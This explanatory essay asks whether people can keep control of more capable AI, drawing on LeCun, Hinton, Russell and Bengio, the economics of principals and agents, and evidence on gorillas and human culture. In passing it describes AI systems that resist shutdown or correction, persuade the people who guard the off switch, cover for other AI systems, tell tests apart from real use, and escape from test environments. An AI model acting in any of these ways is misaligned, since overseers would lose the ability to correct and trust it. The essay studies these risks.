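Some researchers expect machines to surpass people in every kind of thinking but still expect people to stay in charge. Their argument starts with the control that AI developers have over their systems, which gorillas never had over humans. Developers design the systems, decide what they learn, and keep only those that treat people well. If a company dislikes how a new system behaves, it can go back to an earlier copy and train that one differently.

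This large difference answers the claim that a less intelligent species must always end up like the gorillas. But it helps only if developers know what they want from a system and can tell whether they have got it. They could give it a badly worded instruction, a risk gorillas never faced with humans. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the danger to the designers, writing that the objectives that could set a machine against people "will be ones that we ourselves have inserted". He compares the designers to someone with three wishes from a genie, who always uses the third to undo the first two.

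Anyone who relies on design therefore has to explain what people should build. LeCun, Hinton, Russell and Bengio give different answers.

### The professor and the gifted student

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation for the journal *Daedalus*, LeCun told James Manyika, a senior Google executive, that for a long time scientists would deal with very capable machines as a professor deals with a PhD student. The professor suggests an area to explore, and the student comes back with something interesting. Even if the machines do better research than people, he said, "we will still be their boss" and will tell them what to work on. He noted that, unlike the machines, a PhD student eventually becomes independent.

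LeCun also said that when he ran research laboratories, he hired the best people, gave them "a very long leash" and got out of their way, because a manager who directs scientists closely gets only the results he expected. Manyika asked whether people should treat the best AI systems in the same way. LeCun answered that this would make sense only if researchers had already found all the main ideas in AI, which he doesn't believe. This leaves a difficulty for later, because if the best discoveries come from researchers whom nobody supervises closely, a boss who wants discoveries from machines has a reason to supervise them less.

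The professor's example doesn't explain why a machine would do as it was told. For that, LeCun relies on a design he calls objective-driven AI. The system has a world model, which predicts the state of the world after each possible action, and it searches for a plan that reaches its goal. Guardrails rule out some of the plans. In symbols, the system chooses the plan a that makes the cost C(a) as small as possible, subject to

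G₁(a) ≤ 0, G₂(a) ≤ 0, and so on,

where C(a) measures how far the plan falls short of the goal and each G measures how badly the plan would break one guardrail. A large enough reward could outweigh the coffee robot's penalties, but no reward makes a forbidden plan available.

The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives examples of LeCun's guardrails. The two broad ones are empathy and subservience to humans. Many others would be simple rules, such as not swinging an arm around near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. According to a remark reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun thinks today's language models are intrinsically unsafe because they have no objectives and only imitate the people who wrote their training text.

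The kitchen-knife rule is a good guardrail because a robot can measure how far away people are. Nobody knows how to measure subservience or empathy that way. LeCun has proposed a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" module that could, among other things, make the machine feel good when "perceiving joy in nearby humans". *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment* quotes this passage and argues that the design doesn't yet solve the problem of giving a machine the right motives. A machine built to perceive joy could drug people, or keep miserable people out of the room. The constraint holds by construction, but it covers only what the designers wrote down and the world model can predict.

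### What employers can do about clever employees

People have long employed experts whose work they can't judge. Economists call anyone who acts on another's behalf an agent and the person they act for the principal, and have studied how much principals lose when they can't judge the agent's work. In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson (2008) compared houses that American estate agents sold for clients with the agents' own houses. The agents' own houses sold for 3.7 percent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. An individual agent typically kept about 1.5 percent of the price, so an extra $10,000 for the client earned the agent only $150, which hardly paid for another week of showings.

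The clients lost some money to better-informed agents, but they still sold their houses and kept most of the proceeds. The economist Robin Hanson has argued on such grounds that research on principals and agents gives no reason to expect disaster from more intelligent agents. This is a fair description of the research, but the agents in it are people, who live under the same laws as their clients and rarely have a chance to take everything.

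Monitoring works best when checking a job is easier than doing it. A mathematician can run a long proof through a checking program, however clever the machine that wrote it, but nobody can check a twenty-year plan for the economy that way. Developers can still watch a machine more closely than any employer can watch an accountant. They can record everything it does, put it through the same situation a thousand times with small changes, and give it chances to steal money to see whether it does. These tests lose much of their value if the machine can tell them apart from real work.

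Contracts give the agent something to lose. Suppose an agent would gain b by cheating, would lose L if caught, and has a probability q of being caught. An agent who cares only about these amounts stays honest when

qL > b.

Of the economists' remedies, contracts are the least applicable to machines. An accountant who could steal £50,000 but would lose a career worth £1 million if caught stays honest when the chance of detection is above 5 percent. A machine has no career or mortgage. To threaten it with a loss, developers would have to make it value something they could take away, such as its continued operation, which would give it a motive to resist being switched off. The threat also works only while people can still carry it out.

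Competition between experts carries over better to AI. A homeowner can ask three estate agents for a valuation, and a company can pay auditors to look for mistakes. A second opinion from an AI costs very little, but it is less useful if it comes from a copy of the same system, which would probably miss the same mistakes, or from a system that would gain by covering up for the first one.

A PhD student keeps to the agreed topic partly because the professor has to approve the thesis. LeCun's machines would not need a degree, so his guardrails would have to provide the control that a professor gets partly from the university.

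### The baby and its mother

Hinton calls the boss-and-assistant view of AI "hopeless" if the assistant is more intelligent than the boss. In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he compared this view to *Star Trek*, in which the captain says "make it so" and other people work out how. In his view, an off switch wouldn't keep the boss in control either, because the machine would tell whoever guarded the switch that the electricity would fail and people would starve without the machine.

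Geoffrey Hinton has remarked that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. In *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*, an interview published by The Spectator in June 2023, he asked the journalist to think of a case where they do. He ruled out the Covid virus, which harms people but isn't in charge of them. The only example he knew was a baby controlling its mother, and he explained why it offered little comfort. The mother "is wired so that she can't stand the baby crying", she cares about the baby's welfare, and the two are closer in intelligence than he expects people and machines to be.

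In August 2025 Hinton based a proposal on the exception. He told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI systems "maternal instincts", as Rogelberg (2025) reports in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. He expected most AI systems with this instinct to keep it even if they could remove it, because they would not want people to die.

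The baby's cry works because of what the mother is like. The same cry would not bring a passing wolf to feed the baby. Biologists explain much of a mother's care by Hamilton's rule, which states that natural selection favours helping a relative when

rB > C,

where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely they are related. For a mother and child r is one half, so selection can favour a mother who gives up 10 units of her own reproductive prospects to add more than 20 to her baby's. Between a person and a machine r is zero. Evolution did the work in Hinton's example, and for machines the developers would have to do it.

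It is also doubtful that the baby controls the mother. When a tired baby screams because it wants to stay up, she puts it to bed anyway. She is dominant in the sense that her aims prevail when the two conflict. She uses her position for the baby's good, so the baby is safe but not in charge. Hinton accepts this and says that people would be the babies. His proposal could therefore save people from the danger of extinction that gorillas face. But it might not give them autonomy, which is also at issue in Russell's gorilla problem and which babies gain as they grow up.

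LeCun described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own. Both men want to build in something like an instinct, and LeCun points out that parental instincts lead many species to care for helpless animals of other species too. But subservience and maternal care can conflict. For example, a subservient machine would pour someone a fourth whisky when asked, while a motherly one may refuse. Hinton has said that he wants mothers rather than assistants because "you can't fire your mother" (quoted by TechCentral.ie).

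Hinton expects a machine that cares about people to keep caring for the same reason that Häggström expects a paperclip machine to resist correction. A system judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has. A machine that cared about people in slightly the wrong way would keep that flaw too, so developers would need to get the maternal instinct right the first time. A reader replying to *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* objected that developers are very far from being able to aim so precisely, and that a near miss could resemble a parent who uses a child for self-gratification. The reader added that even success would infantilize people for the rest of their history.

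Other critics reject the comparison. TechCentral.ie calls it sexist because it assumes that care is feminine. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, replied to Hinton that humans must remain in control from the very beginning, according to Boston Global Forum's *Why AI Needs a Radical Rethink* (2025). A year later she shared a stage with him and called AI a tool, while Andrew Ng, who once led Google's deep-learning team, disputed the idea that AI is becoming "a separate species". Hinton pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had escaped from the sealed environments where companies were testing them, as Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*. The escapes don't make AI a species, but they show that AI systems may not stay contained even if they are tools.

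The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also denies that developers are creating beings. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him calling language models "interactive fiction". His view counts against Hinton's talk of machines that genuinely care, but less against the engineering proposal, since a machine that reliably protected people would be just as useful if it felt nothing.

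Hinton worries that few people are working on the idea. He told a New York conference in 2026 that companies racing to build the most intelligent AI were likely to produce beings that "aren't nice" towards people.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tested a reversed version of Hinton's proposal in a small simulation, where the AI system starts as the child and another network raises it. A few simulated people sometimes get thirsty, and the child network has two steps to bring them water. It can instead earn a reward by working on its own task. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the network must first swap it for clean water.

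Balogh proved that if neither a network's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to another person, changing which outcomes count as harmful does not change the behaviour it learns. Care for that person therefore has to come from outside the network. He then supplied it through a fixed list of harms, a learned measure of how acceptable each action is, and a veto that removes unacceptable actions before the network chooses.

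The veto matters because weaker arrangements fail when the reward for the network's own task grows. If the network multiplied each action's reward by its acceptability, bringing water might have a reward of 3 and an acceptability of 1, while ignoring the request had an acceptability of 0.2. Looking only one step ahead, the network would ignore the thirsty person once the reward for its own task exceeded 15, because 0.2 × 15 is 3. With the veto, no reward is large enough to make it ignore the request. In a second simulated world, where the network had to choose what to say, the protected networks completed all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word.

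This supports LeCun's preference for hard limits and shows that care can survive further training under strict conditions. But the water world has only 27 kinds of situation, and Balogh offers no guarantee outside the worlds he specified. He did not test a child network more capable than its mother. He also has no general result on whether the network would choose to keep the mechanism, the part of Hinton's proposal that most needs support.

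### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell would have a machine learn a person's values instead of giving it a finished set. In his assistance games, a person and a robot both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are. The robot starts with a range of guesses and revises them as it watches what the person chooses, asks for, forbids or leaves alone.

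Such a robot has a reason to let the person stop it, as the coffee robot did with the last of the beans. Let U be the value to the person of something the robot proposes to do, with zero for doing nothing. If the robot decides alone, the best it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0, where E means the average over everything it thinks possible. If it lets a person with good judgement block the bad cases, it expects E[max(U, 0)], and

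E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side can't be smaller, because the person replaces every negative value with zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged. Russell also reports that a robot unsure of people's preferences will tend to disturb the world as little as possible.

As in the coffee example, the gain disappears once the robot is certain. This would do no harm if the robot were always right when it was certain, but it has to learn from people, who often act against their own wishes. In Russell's example, a chess player makes a losing move, and a machine that assumes he is perfectly rational concludes that he wanted to lose.

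A household machine that has watched a woman smoke for thirty years may become almost certain that she wants cigarettes. When she tells it to stop buying them, it may treat the order as a passing mood. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) showed that mistakes in such a robot's assumptions about what people could want can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. So Russell's machine needs a good enough account of human psychology before people can trust it to defer, and a machine with a bad account may have learned to discount the person who could correct it.

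Russell lists other unsolved problems. Preferences change, and a machine might gradually mould people into wanting things that are easier to provide. A machine must also weigh one person's wishes against another's. Someone who wants to take over the world could build a machine without the safeguards. Even if all goes well, he fears that people may hand over the running of civilization and grow feeble, as they do in E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909).

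### A scientist with no ambitions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system without goals, called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that could account for the evidence, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. If asked whether a new drug will damage the liver, the system might put the chance at 12 percent, but it would have no preference about whether anyone took the drug.

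LeCun calls his advice "the exact opposite" of Bengio's because he thinks no system can do anything useful without an objective. The two are partly talking about different things. Developers would train Scientist AI to predict accurately, which is an objective, but Bengio wants it to have no preference about how its answers affect the world. A weather forecasting program can be very useful without any such preference.

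It is much harder to stop people from adding the goals back. A manager could ask the system which action would most probably raise profits, take that action, report what happened and ask again. If a short program did this instead of the manager, the program and the system together would be an agent. Companies already sell agents because customers want work done as well as questions answered, so a goalless system would have to compete with those agents.

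As a partial answer, Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI as a guard. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. The limit would have to be very low, because if it were one in a thousand per action, an agent that took 10,000 actions could cause up to ten serious harms on average without being blocked. The guard would also protect only against agents whose owners agreed to use it.

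### Bees, horses and companies

Unequal species often live together to the benefit of both. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and generally leave the infants alone. Researchers who followed the wolves found that they caught rodents in 67 percent of attempts among the monkeys, compared with 25 percent elsewhere. A wolf that attacked an infant would lose a good hunting ground. People also have good reason to protect the honeybees that pollinate their crops, even though bees cannot force them to. Perhaps smarter machines would have reason to protect people too.

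The arrangement lasts only while the weaker party provides more than it costs. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and lorries did the work more cheaply. Economists point out that even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade by doing what he is least bad at, but this doesn't guarantee that his work will pay for his food, and the horses' work didn't pay for theirs. Butler had promised people a position as comfortable as the horse's some fifty years before tractors replaced horses. Bees are still useful, but they aren't independent, since beekeepers choose their queens and take their honey.

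Companies are a more encouraging comparison, because people already govern organizations that can do far more than any individual. No shareholder in an aircraft manufacturer could build an airliner alone, but shareholders can vote out the board, and a judge who knows nothing about aircraft design can fine the company or close it. Unlike bees, shareholders and judges have authority over the more capable party.

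But a company consists of people. It can't make decisions faster than they can meet, its staff can refuse an order or take documents to a newspaper, and its directors can go to prison. A court relies on these limits when it fines a company. If an AI system did the company's work without staff, most of them would disappear, even if the law stayed the same.

Control over companies has also failed for long periods. The East India Company, a London trading firm, came to rule much of India with about 260,000 soldiers, at times twice as many as the British army had. Parliament began passing laws to restrain the company in 1773 and ended its rule in 1858, after a major rebellion. Parliament could do this because the directors lived in London under its laws and the company's officers could work for the Crown instead. The Indians whom the company had governed for a century had neither means of controlling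 it.

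## What made humans dominant over other animals

The gorilla analogy assumes that humans decide the fate of gorillas because humans are more intelligent. Biologists have counted gorillas and studied why their numbers rise and fall, so there is good evidence on how far humans decide the gorillas' fate. It is harder to settle whether intelligence is the reason they can.

### What has happened to gorillas

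Nearly 99 percent of all gorillas are western lowland gorillas, one of four subspecies. *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees* (Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues, 2018) combined surveys of 59 sites in western equatorial Africa and estimated that 361,919 western lowland gorillas were alive in 2013, not counting unweaned infants. The population had been about 449,300 eight years earlier, so it was shrinking by about 2.7 percent a year. If that rate has continued, about 250,000 are left in 2026.

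The other subspecies are far rarer. Grauer's gorilla, the largest primate on Earth, lives only in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo. A 2016 estimate put its population at 3,800, and the Los Angeles Times still used that figure in *Reintroduced Grauer’s gorilla is raising baby in Central African national park* (2026). But *Changes in Grauer's gorilla (Gorilla beringei graueri) and other primate populations* (Plumptre, Kirkby and colleagues, 2021) had already raised the estimate to 6,800 after a more thorough survey. Even so, the population has fallen by roughly 60 percent in about twenty years, according to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). Probably fewer than 300 Cross River gorillas survive, on the border of Nigeria and Cameroon. They live in scattered groups, and *Abundance Annex*, a list of ape counts by site, shows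 no more than 50 at any Cross River site.

Strindberg and colleagues tested which conditions best predicted how many western gorillas lived in a place, but did not estimate what share of the losses came from hunting, disease or habitat loss. The best predictor was whether the site had wildlife guards, followed by whether Ebola had struck there in the previous twenty years, the distance to the nearest road and the height of the forest canopy. In their model, unguarded forest 25 kilometres from a road held 52 percent fewer gorilla nests than guarded forest half a kilometre from one. Guards matter mainly because they deter poachers, so this result suggests that hunting is the largest threat. Time reported in 2016 that the IUCN also blamed hunting for most of the recent decline in great apes.

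Ebola has been as deadly as hunting where it has struck. The worst outbreaks killed 90 to 95 percent of the apes in an area. Affected forest makes up about 8 percent of the western gorillas' range, and a model predicted 75 percent fewer nests there. Maisels, Strindberg and colleagues report in *Gorilla gorilla ssp. gorilla* that Gabon lost half its gorillas between 1983 and 2000. Clearing land in the western forests has so far done less damage than hunting or Ebola, and palm-oil companies had rights to less than 1 percent of the range. Roads harm gorillas mostly by letting hunters in.

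These findings support the analogy's description of the gorillas' position. A gorilla beside a guarded road is better off than one deep in unguarded forest, and gorillas had no influence over where the guards were posted. But humans don't control everything that happens to gorillas. Ebola is a virus with no intelligence, and nobody can yet prevent it from spreading among wild apes.

Hunters have done more harm to gorillas than farmers have, although the analogy usually pictures a farmer who clears the forest without thinking about gorillas. The farmer is still the better comparison for AI, because a hunter who sells gorilla meat wants the animal itself, and machines would have little use for human bodies.

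Every country with gorillas forbids killing them, but some people have shot them anyway, so humans have not acted as one group toward the species. If the analogy extends this far, the good intentions of most machines might not protect people from the rest.

### The mountain gorillas' recovery

Mountain gorillas have done much better. Their numbers rose from fewer than 620 in the 1980s to at least 1,063 by the late 2010s. UC Davis' *Mountain Gorilla Numbers on the Rise* places 604 of these in the Virunga mountains and 459 in and around Bwindi, a forest in Uganda. A new census is nearly complete, and an official quoted in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) says preliminary data show further growth.

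The trend in Bwindi is less certain than the overall trend. Researchers there search the forest on foot and identify gorillas from their dung. According to The Conversation, each full sweep missed more than half of the groups and solitary animals, so a higher count may only mean that researchers found more of the gorillas already there.

Guards, vets and money brought about the recovery. Tourists pay to see the gorillas, and nearby villages receive part of the revenue, which gives people a reason to tolerate them. Senckenberg warns that the gains could quickly reverse if protection stopped. The gorillas also have limited room to spread, because their forest in Bwindi is not growing, as ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park to keep people out* (2026) reports. People farm right up to the edge of the park.

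Mountain gorillas' prospects have improved a great deal since the 1980s, which is evidence that a much more powerful species can choose to help a weaker one and succeed. The improvement took deliberate effort by people who cared about gorillas, working against others who did not. The gorillas have no more control over their prospects now than they had then.

### Elephants, mice and chimpanzees

If intelligence brings dominance, it should do so in other pairs of species too. AI Impacts objects that elephants don't dominate insects, and Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice. These pairs are weak tests, because an elephant and a beetle rarely want the same thing. Chimpanzees and gorillas make a better test, because the ranges of the central chimpanzee and the western lowland gorilla overlap by 97 percent, and both eat a lot of fruit when they can get it.

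In the wild, chimpanzees use tools much more inventively than gorillas do, fishing for termites with stems and, in some places, cracking nuts with stones. But they don't control how many gorillas there are. Strindberg and colleagues estimated that there were nearly three gorillas for every chimpanzee in these forests. In 2019, researchers in Loango National Park in Gabon twice saw a large party of chimpanzees attack a few gorillas and kill an infant. Elsewhere, the two species feed in the same tree without fighting. They also share parts of the forest in Bwindi, where The Independent's *BWINDI FOREST* reports a count of 426 chimpanzees.

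Chimpanzees cope better with human hunters than gorillas do. Strindberg and colleagues found no significant change in chimpanzee numbers, while gorilla numbers fell by almost a fifth. At the sites compared in eastern Congo, gorilla density fell by 87 percent and chimpanzee density by 22 percent. The researchers attribute this to social habits. Gorillas travel in stable groups of about ten, and the adult male stands his ground to defend the others, which makes him an easy target for hunters with guns. Chimpanzees split into small parties and slip away quietly. This may take some intelligence, although deer avoid hunters in much the same way.

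Having more neurons does not always give a species more power either. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement. The long-finned pilot whale has roughly twice as many neurons as a person in its neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with thought in mammals, yet people in the Faroe Islands drive pilot whales ashore and eat them. However, neuron counts are a crude measure of intelligence, and whales also lack hands and cannot light fires under water.

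In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) questions whether intelligence is good for a species. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. A wide geographic range helped groups of animals survive mass extinctions, but no study he cites found that intelligence did. Mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. Klotz adds that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species that uses it, since only humans have built weapons that could wipe out their own species.

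But a species can last a long time without having power. Horseshoe crabs are an ancient lineage, yet drug companies catch hundreds of thousands of them a year and drain some of their blood to test vaccines for contamination. The link between large brains and slow breeding also has no counterpart in software, which people can copy in minutes. Klotz's point about weapons does apply to machines, and it applies equally to well-behaved and badly behaved ones.

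### A threshold that one species crossed

Defenders of the analogy can reply that comparisons among animals are irrelevant because intelligence brings general control only above some threshold. A clever animal below the threshold uses its intelligence within a narrow way of life, while a species above it can invent an answer to almost any problem, so other animals' claws, speed or hiding places don't stay effective for long. Sudden changes like this occur in nature. If each splitting atom in a lump of uranium splits 0.99 others on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.01 it grows until something stops it.

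Only one living species has crossed the supposed threshold. Humans differ from chimpanzees in reasoning, but also in language, dexterity, cooking, length of childhood and willingness to cooperate with strangers. Any of these, or several together, could mark the threshold, and we can't tell which from a single case.

A threshold would also make it harder to argue from animals to machines. Humans, unlike gorillas, are already above it, so a more intelligent machine would meet a species that can also invent, plan and recognize a threat. There may be another threshold higher up, or power may keep growing with intelligence beyond the first one, but the history of gorillas is not evidence for either.

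The timing is also hard to explain by brain size alone. People with brains about as large as today's have existed for some 300,000 years, and for most of that time they probably numbered no more than a few million. They began farming about 12,000 years ago. Hunters had already shown considerable power by then, since many of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas died out after people arrived, although researchers dispute how much of this was due to the climate. Still, humans gained the power to clear a forest or melt an ice cap very late, through a growing stock of tools and knowledge rather than larger brains.

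### What toddlers do better than apes

A rival explanation is cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that people pass on and improve over generations, beyond what any one of them could invent. On this account, humans dominate gorillas because each person inherits the work of many others, and an individual human may not be much cleverer than an ape.

Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this idea in 2007. They gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward under moving cups, judging which of two amounts was larger, or choosing the right tool. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze, understanding a pointing finger, or copying how someone got a toy out of a tube.

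| | Physical tasks, correct | Social tasks, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | about 36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | about 33% |

The children were no better than chimpanzees at dealing with objects, but about twice as good at learning from and communicating with others. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a special set of social skills, which appear early and give children access to their group's knowledge.

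Critics such as the primatologist Frans de Waal pointed out that the testers were human. The children dealt with their own species, often with a parent nearby, whereas the apes had to read the gestures of another species. This could explain part of the gap on the social tasks. It can't easily explain the tie on the physical tasks, where any unfairness would also have favoured the children. Two-year-olds are also far from their full abilities, so the experiment could not show how much of an adult's advantage comes from teaching and how much from a brain that has finished growing.

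In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues tested cumulative learning with a three-stage puzzle box. Each stage built on the one before and gave a better reward. In five of eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, at least two children reached the last stage within two and a half hours. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it in 30 hours, and no capuchin monkey did in 53. The children told one another what to do, copied one another and sometimes gave away the stickers they had won, while the chimpanzees and capuchins did almost none of this.

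People can even improve a tool without understanding it. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked students to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. The students worked in chains of five, and each saw the previous student's last two attempts. Average speed rose along the chains from about 124 metres an hour to about 146, close to the maximum of 154. The later students understood the physics no better than the first.

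A small advantage in passing things on can have a very large effect. Suppose a group invents one useful thing in each generation, and each thing it knows has a probability r of surviving into the next. In the long run, the group will hold on average

1 / (1 − r)

inventions. If r is 0.5, that is 2. If r is 0.9 it is 10, and if r is 0.99 it is 100. The people in the last group are no more inventive than those in the first, but they have fifty times as much to work with.

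This gives defenders of a threshold a mechanism, since a slightly better learner could gain enormously. It also makes the dispute less clear, because learning from others is itself a cognitive ability, and someone who counts it as part of intelligence can say that intelligence explains human dominance. The two accounts still make different predictions about a very clever individual with no culture to draw on.

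### Explorers who starved

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, collected cases of this kind in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek on their way back from crossing Australia. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers learned to gather nardoo but did not prepare it as the Yandruwandha did. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and traditional preparation seems to reduce its effects. Burke and Wills ate large amounts, grew weaker and died. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

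Historians disagree about how much of the harm came from the enzyme and how much from ordinary starvation. Either way, educated men died in a place where other people raised children. Similarly, on Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1845, ice trapped both ships near King William Island and all 129 men died, although Inuit families had hunted in the area for centuries. This comparison is less fair, because so many men in one place would have struggled to find enough seals even if they had known how to hunt them.

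A whole society can lose knowledge too. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people among the Inuit of north-west Greenland. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows or three-pronged fishing spears, and went without them for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again. They had lost these skills because the people who knew them died before passing them on, not because anyone had become less intelligent.

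### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich's most ambitious example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits on record. Archaeologists have found that their ancestors made bone tools until about 3,500 years ago and ate fish until about 3,800 years ago. In 2004 Henrich proposed that the population had been too small to keep up its more difficult skills.

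In his model everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but an occasional learner does better than the teacher, by luck or ingenuity. A larger group has more learners and so more of these improvements. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where N is the number of people who learn from one another, α is the typical loss in copying and β is how much the results vary. The skill holds steady when N equals e raised to the power α/β − 0.577. If α/β is 7, about 600 people are enough to preserve it. For a harder skill, with α/β at 9, it takes about 4,500, and on an island with 4,000 people that skill would slowly decline.

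The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on environment than on population size, and that people make elaborate tools where food is risky to obtain. Tasmanians may have given up fish because seals and shellfish offered more fat for less work. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person, since children in small societies mostly learn from their parents. They also argued that the archaeological evidence for a link between population size and technology is weak. Much of what is known about Tasmanian tools comes from colonists who were destroying the society they described and may have missed or belittled much of its technology.

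Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for Henrich's model, but the general claim about culture does not depend on it. The Greenland case involves a known epidemic and a recovery that began when teachers arrived, so the loss there is much harder to explain as a sensible choice.

### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Neanderthals and modern humans are the closest example of two highly intelligent species competing. Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of modern humans, and they made complex stone tools, used fire and hunted large animals. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, several thousand years after modern humans began settling in Europe. If modern humans won because they were more intelligent, this would be another example supporting the second species argument.

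Nobody has shown that modern humans were more intelligent than Neanderthals. In 2022 researchers reported that a gene variant found in nearly all living people, but not in Neanderthals, produced more of certain brain cells in laboratory tissue. Other geneticists questioned the finding, and more cells would not necessarily mean better thinking. Modern humans may instead have had larger social networks, which on Henrich's account would have given them better tools even if they were no smarter.

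Neanderthals might have died out simply because their populations were small. They lived in small groups, and DNA from one woman in Siberia shows that her parents were as closely related as half-siblings. In 2019 Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations of different sizes with no modern humans present. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest populations. When the researchers added random swings in births and deaths and the difficulty of finding mates in a sparse population, populations of up to 1,000 could die out within 10,000 years. But Neanderthals had survived hundreds of thousands of years of violent climate change, and it would be a strange coincidence if bad luck had killed them off just when modern humans arrived. A 2020 simulation by the climate scientist Axel Timmermann reproduced the timing of the extinction only when modern humans were better at exploiting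 food.

An advantage of this sort need not have been large. Suppose modern humans raised 2 percent more children per generation than Neanderthals. After 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, their numbers relative to the Neanderthals would have grown about 52-fold (1.02^200), even if neither group planned or noticed the change.

Neanderthals also did not disappear completely, since most people outside Africa get about 2 percent of their DNA from them. Their case shows that a species with a large brain can still be displaced by a similar species, but it does not show that modern humans had better brains.

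### What culture would mean for machines

If humans owe their power to culture, a brilliant machine on its own might be in much the same position as Burke at Cooper Creek. It would depend on chip factories, power stations and the people who run them, many of whom know things they have never written down. An experienced technician may hear that a pump is about to fail without being able to explain how. On this view, power stays with whoever holds all the knowledge and equipment, which at present means human societies. The analogy would then be weaker, because humans would not have gained their power over gorillas through greater individual intelligence.

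But AI systems start out with access to human culture, because their training text gives them more recorded knowledge than any person could read in a lifetime. Gorillas never had such access, and humans developed their culture without any written knowledge from gorillas.

Machines can also pass knowledge on far better than people do. A surgeon needs years to train another surgeon, and much of her skill disappears when she retires. Once a developer has trained an AI system, a copy has all of its abilities immediately. In the formula for inventions, copying without loss amounts to raising r to 1, so the stock grows without limit. Hinton has often pointed out that many copies can also learn different things and then pool what they have learned. This form of the cultural account strengthens the analogy, because if humans came to dominate by being somewhat better than apes at keeping and sharing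 knowledge, a system that is better still at both might have the same kind of advantage over people.

In Henrich's model, perfect copying prevents improvement, because identical copies have no variation and β is zero. Developers can get around this by giving copies different work and training a new version on the results, but then the developers decide which lessons to keep, which gives them some of the control that parents and teachers have over human culture.

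People could also learn from the machines in ways that gorillas cannot learn from people. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 and found that the players made markedly better decisions after Go programs had surpassed them. The players studied the programs' moves and also tried more new moves of their own. This narrowed the gap, but the professionals kept losing to the programs.

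### Whether the gap appeared suddenly

Chimpanzees and humans separated only six or seven million years ago, and a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet humans have been to the Moon. Some people infer that a modest improvement in design could likewise turn a harmless AI system into one that can overpower humanity. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that the history of apes is poor evidence for this.

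His reason is that evolution was not selecting the ancestors of chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to build up culture, because those abilities brought them little benefit at the time. Chimpanzees are therefore probably much worse at them than an animal with such a brain could be. Once selection began to favour these abilities in the human line, there were many easy improvements to make, and progress was fast. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful, so they will probably find the easy improvements early, and each system will probably be only somewhat better than the last.

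This would be reassuring about timing, because people would meet moderately dangerous systems before extremely dangerous ones and could learn from them. But it depends on developers selecting for the abilities that matter. They may not yet know how to measure or train one of those abilities, just as evolution didn't select early apes for culture because it was of no use to them. Finding that ability would bring a sudden gain. Christiano's argument suggests such a gap is less likely, since thousands of well-paid people are looking for it, but it is still possible.

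Gradual progress could still be fast. Christiano used "slow" to describe a future in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year. At its recent rate of about 3 percent, the economy takes more than twenty years to double.

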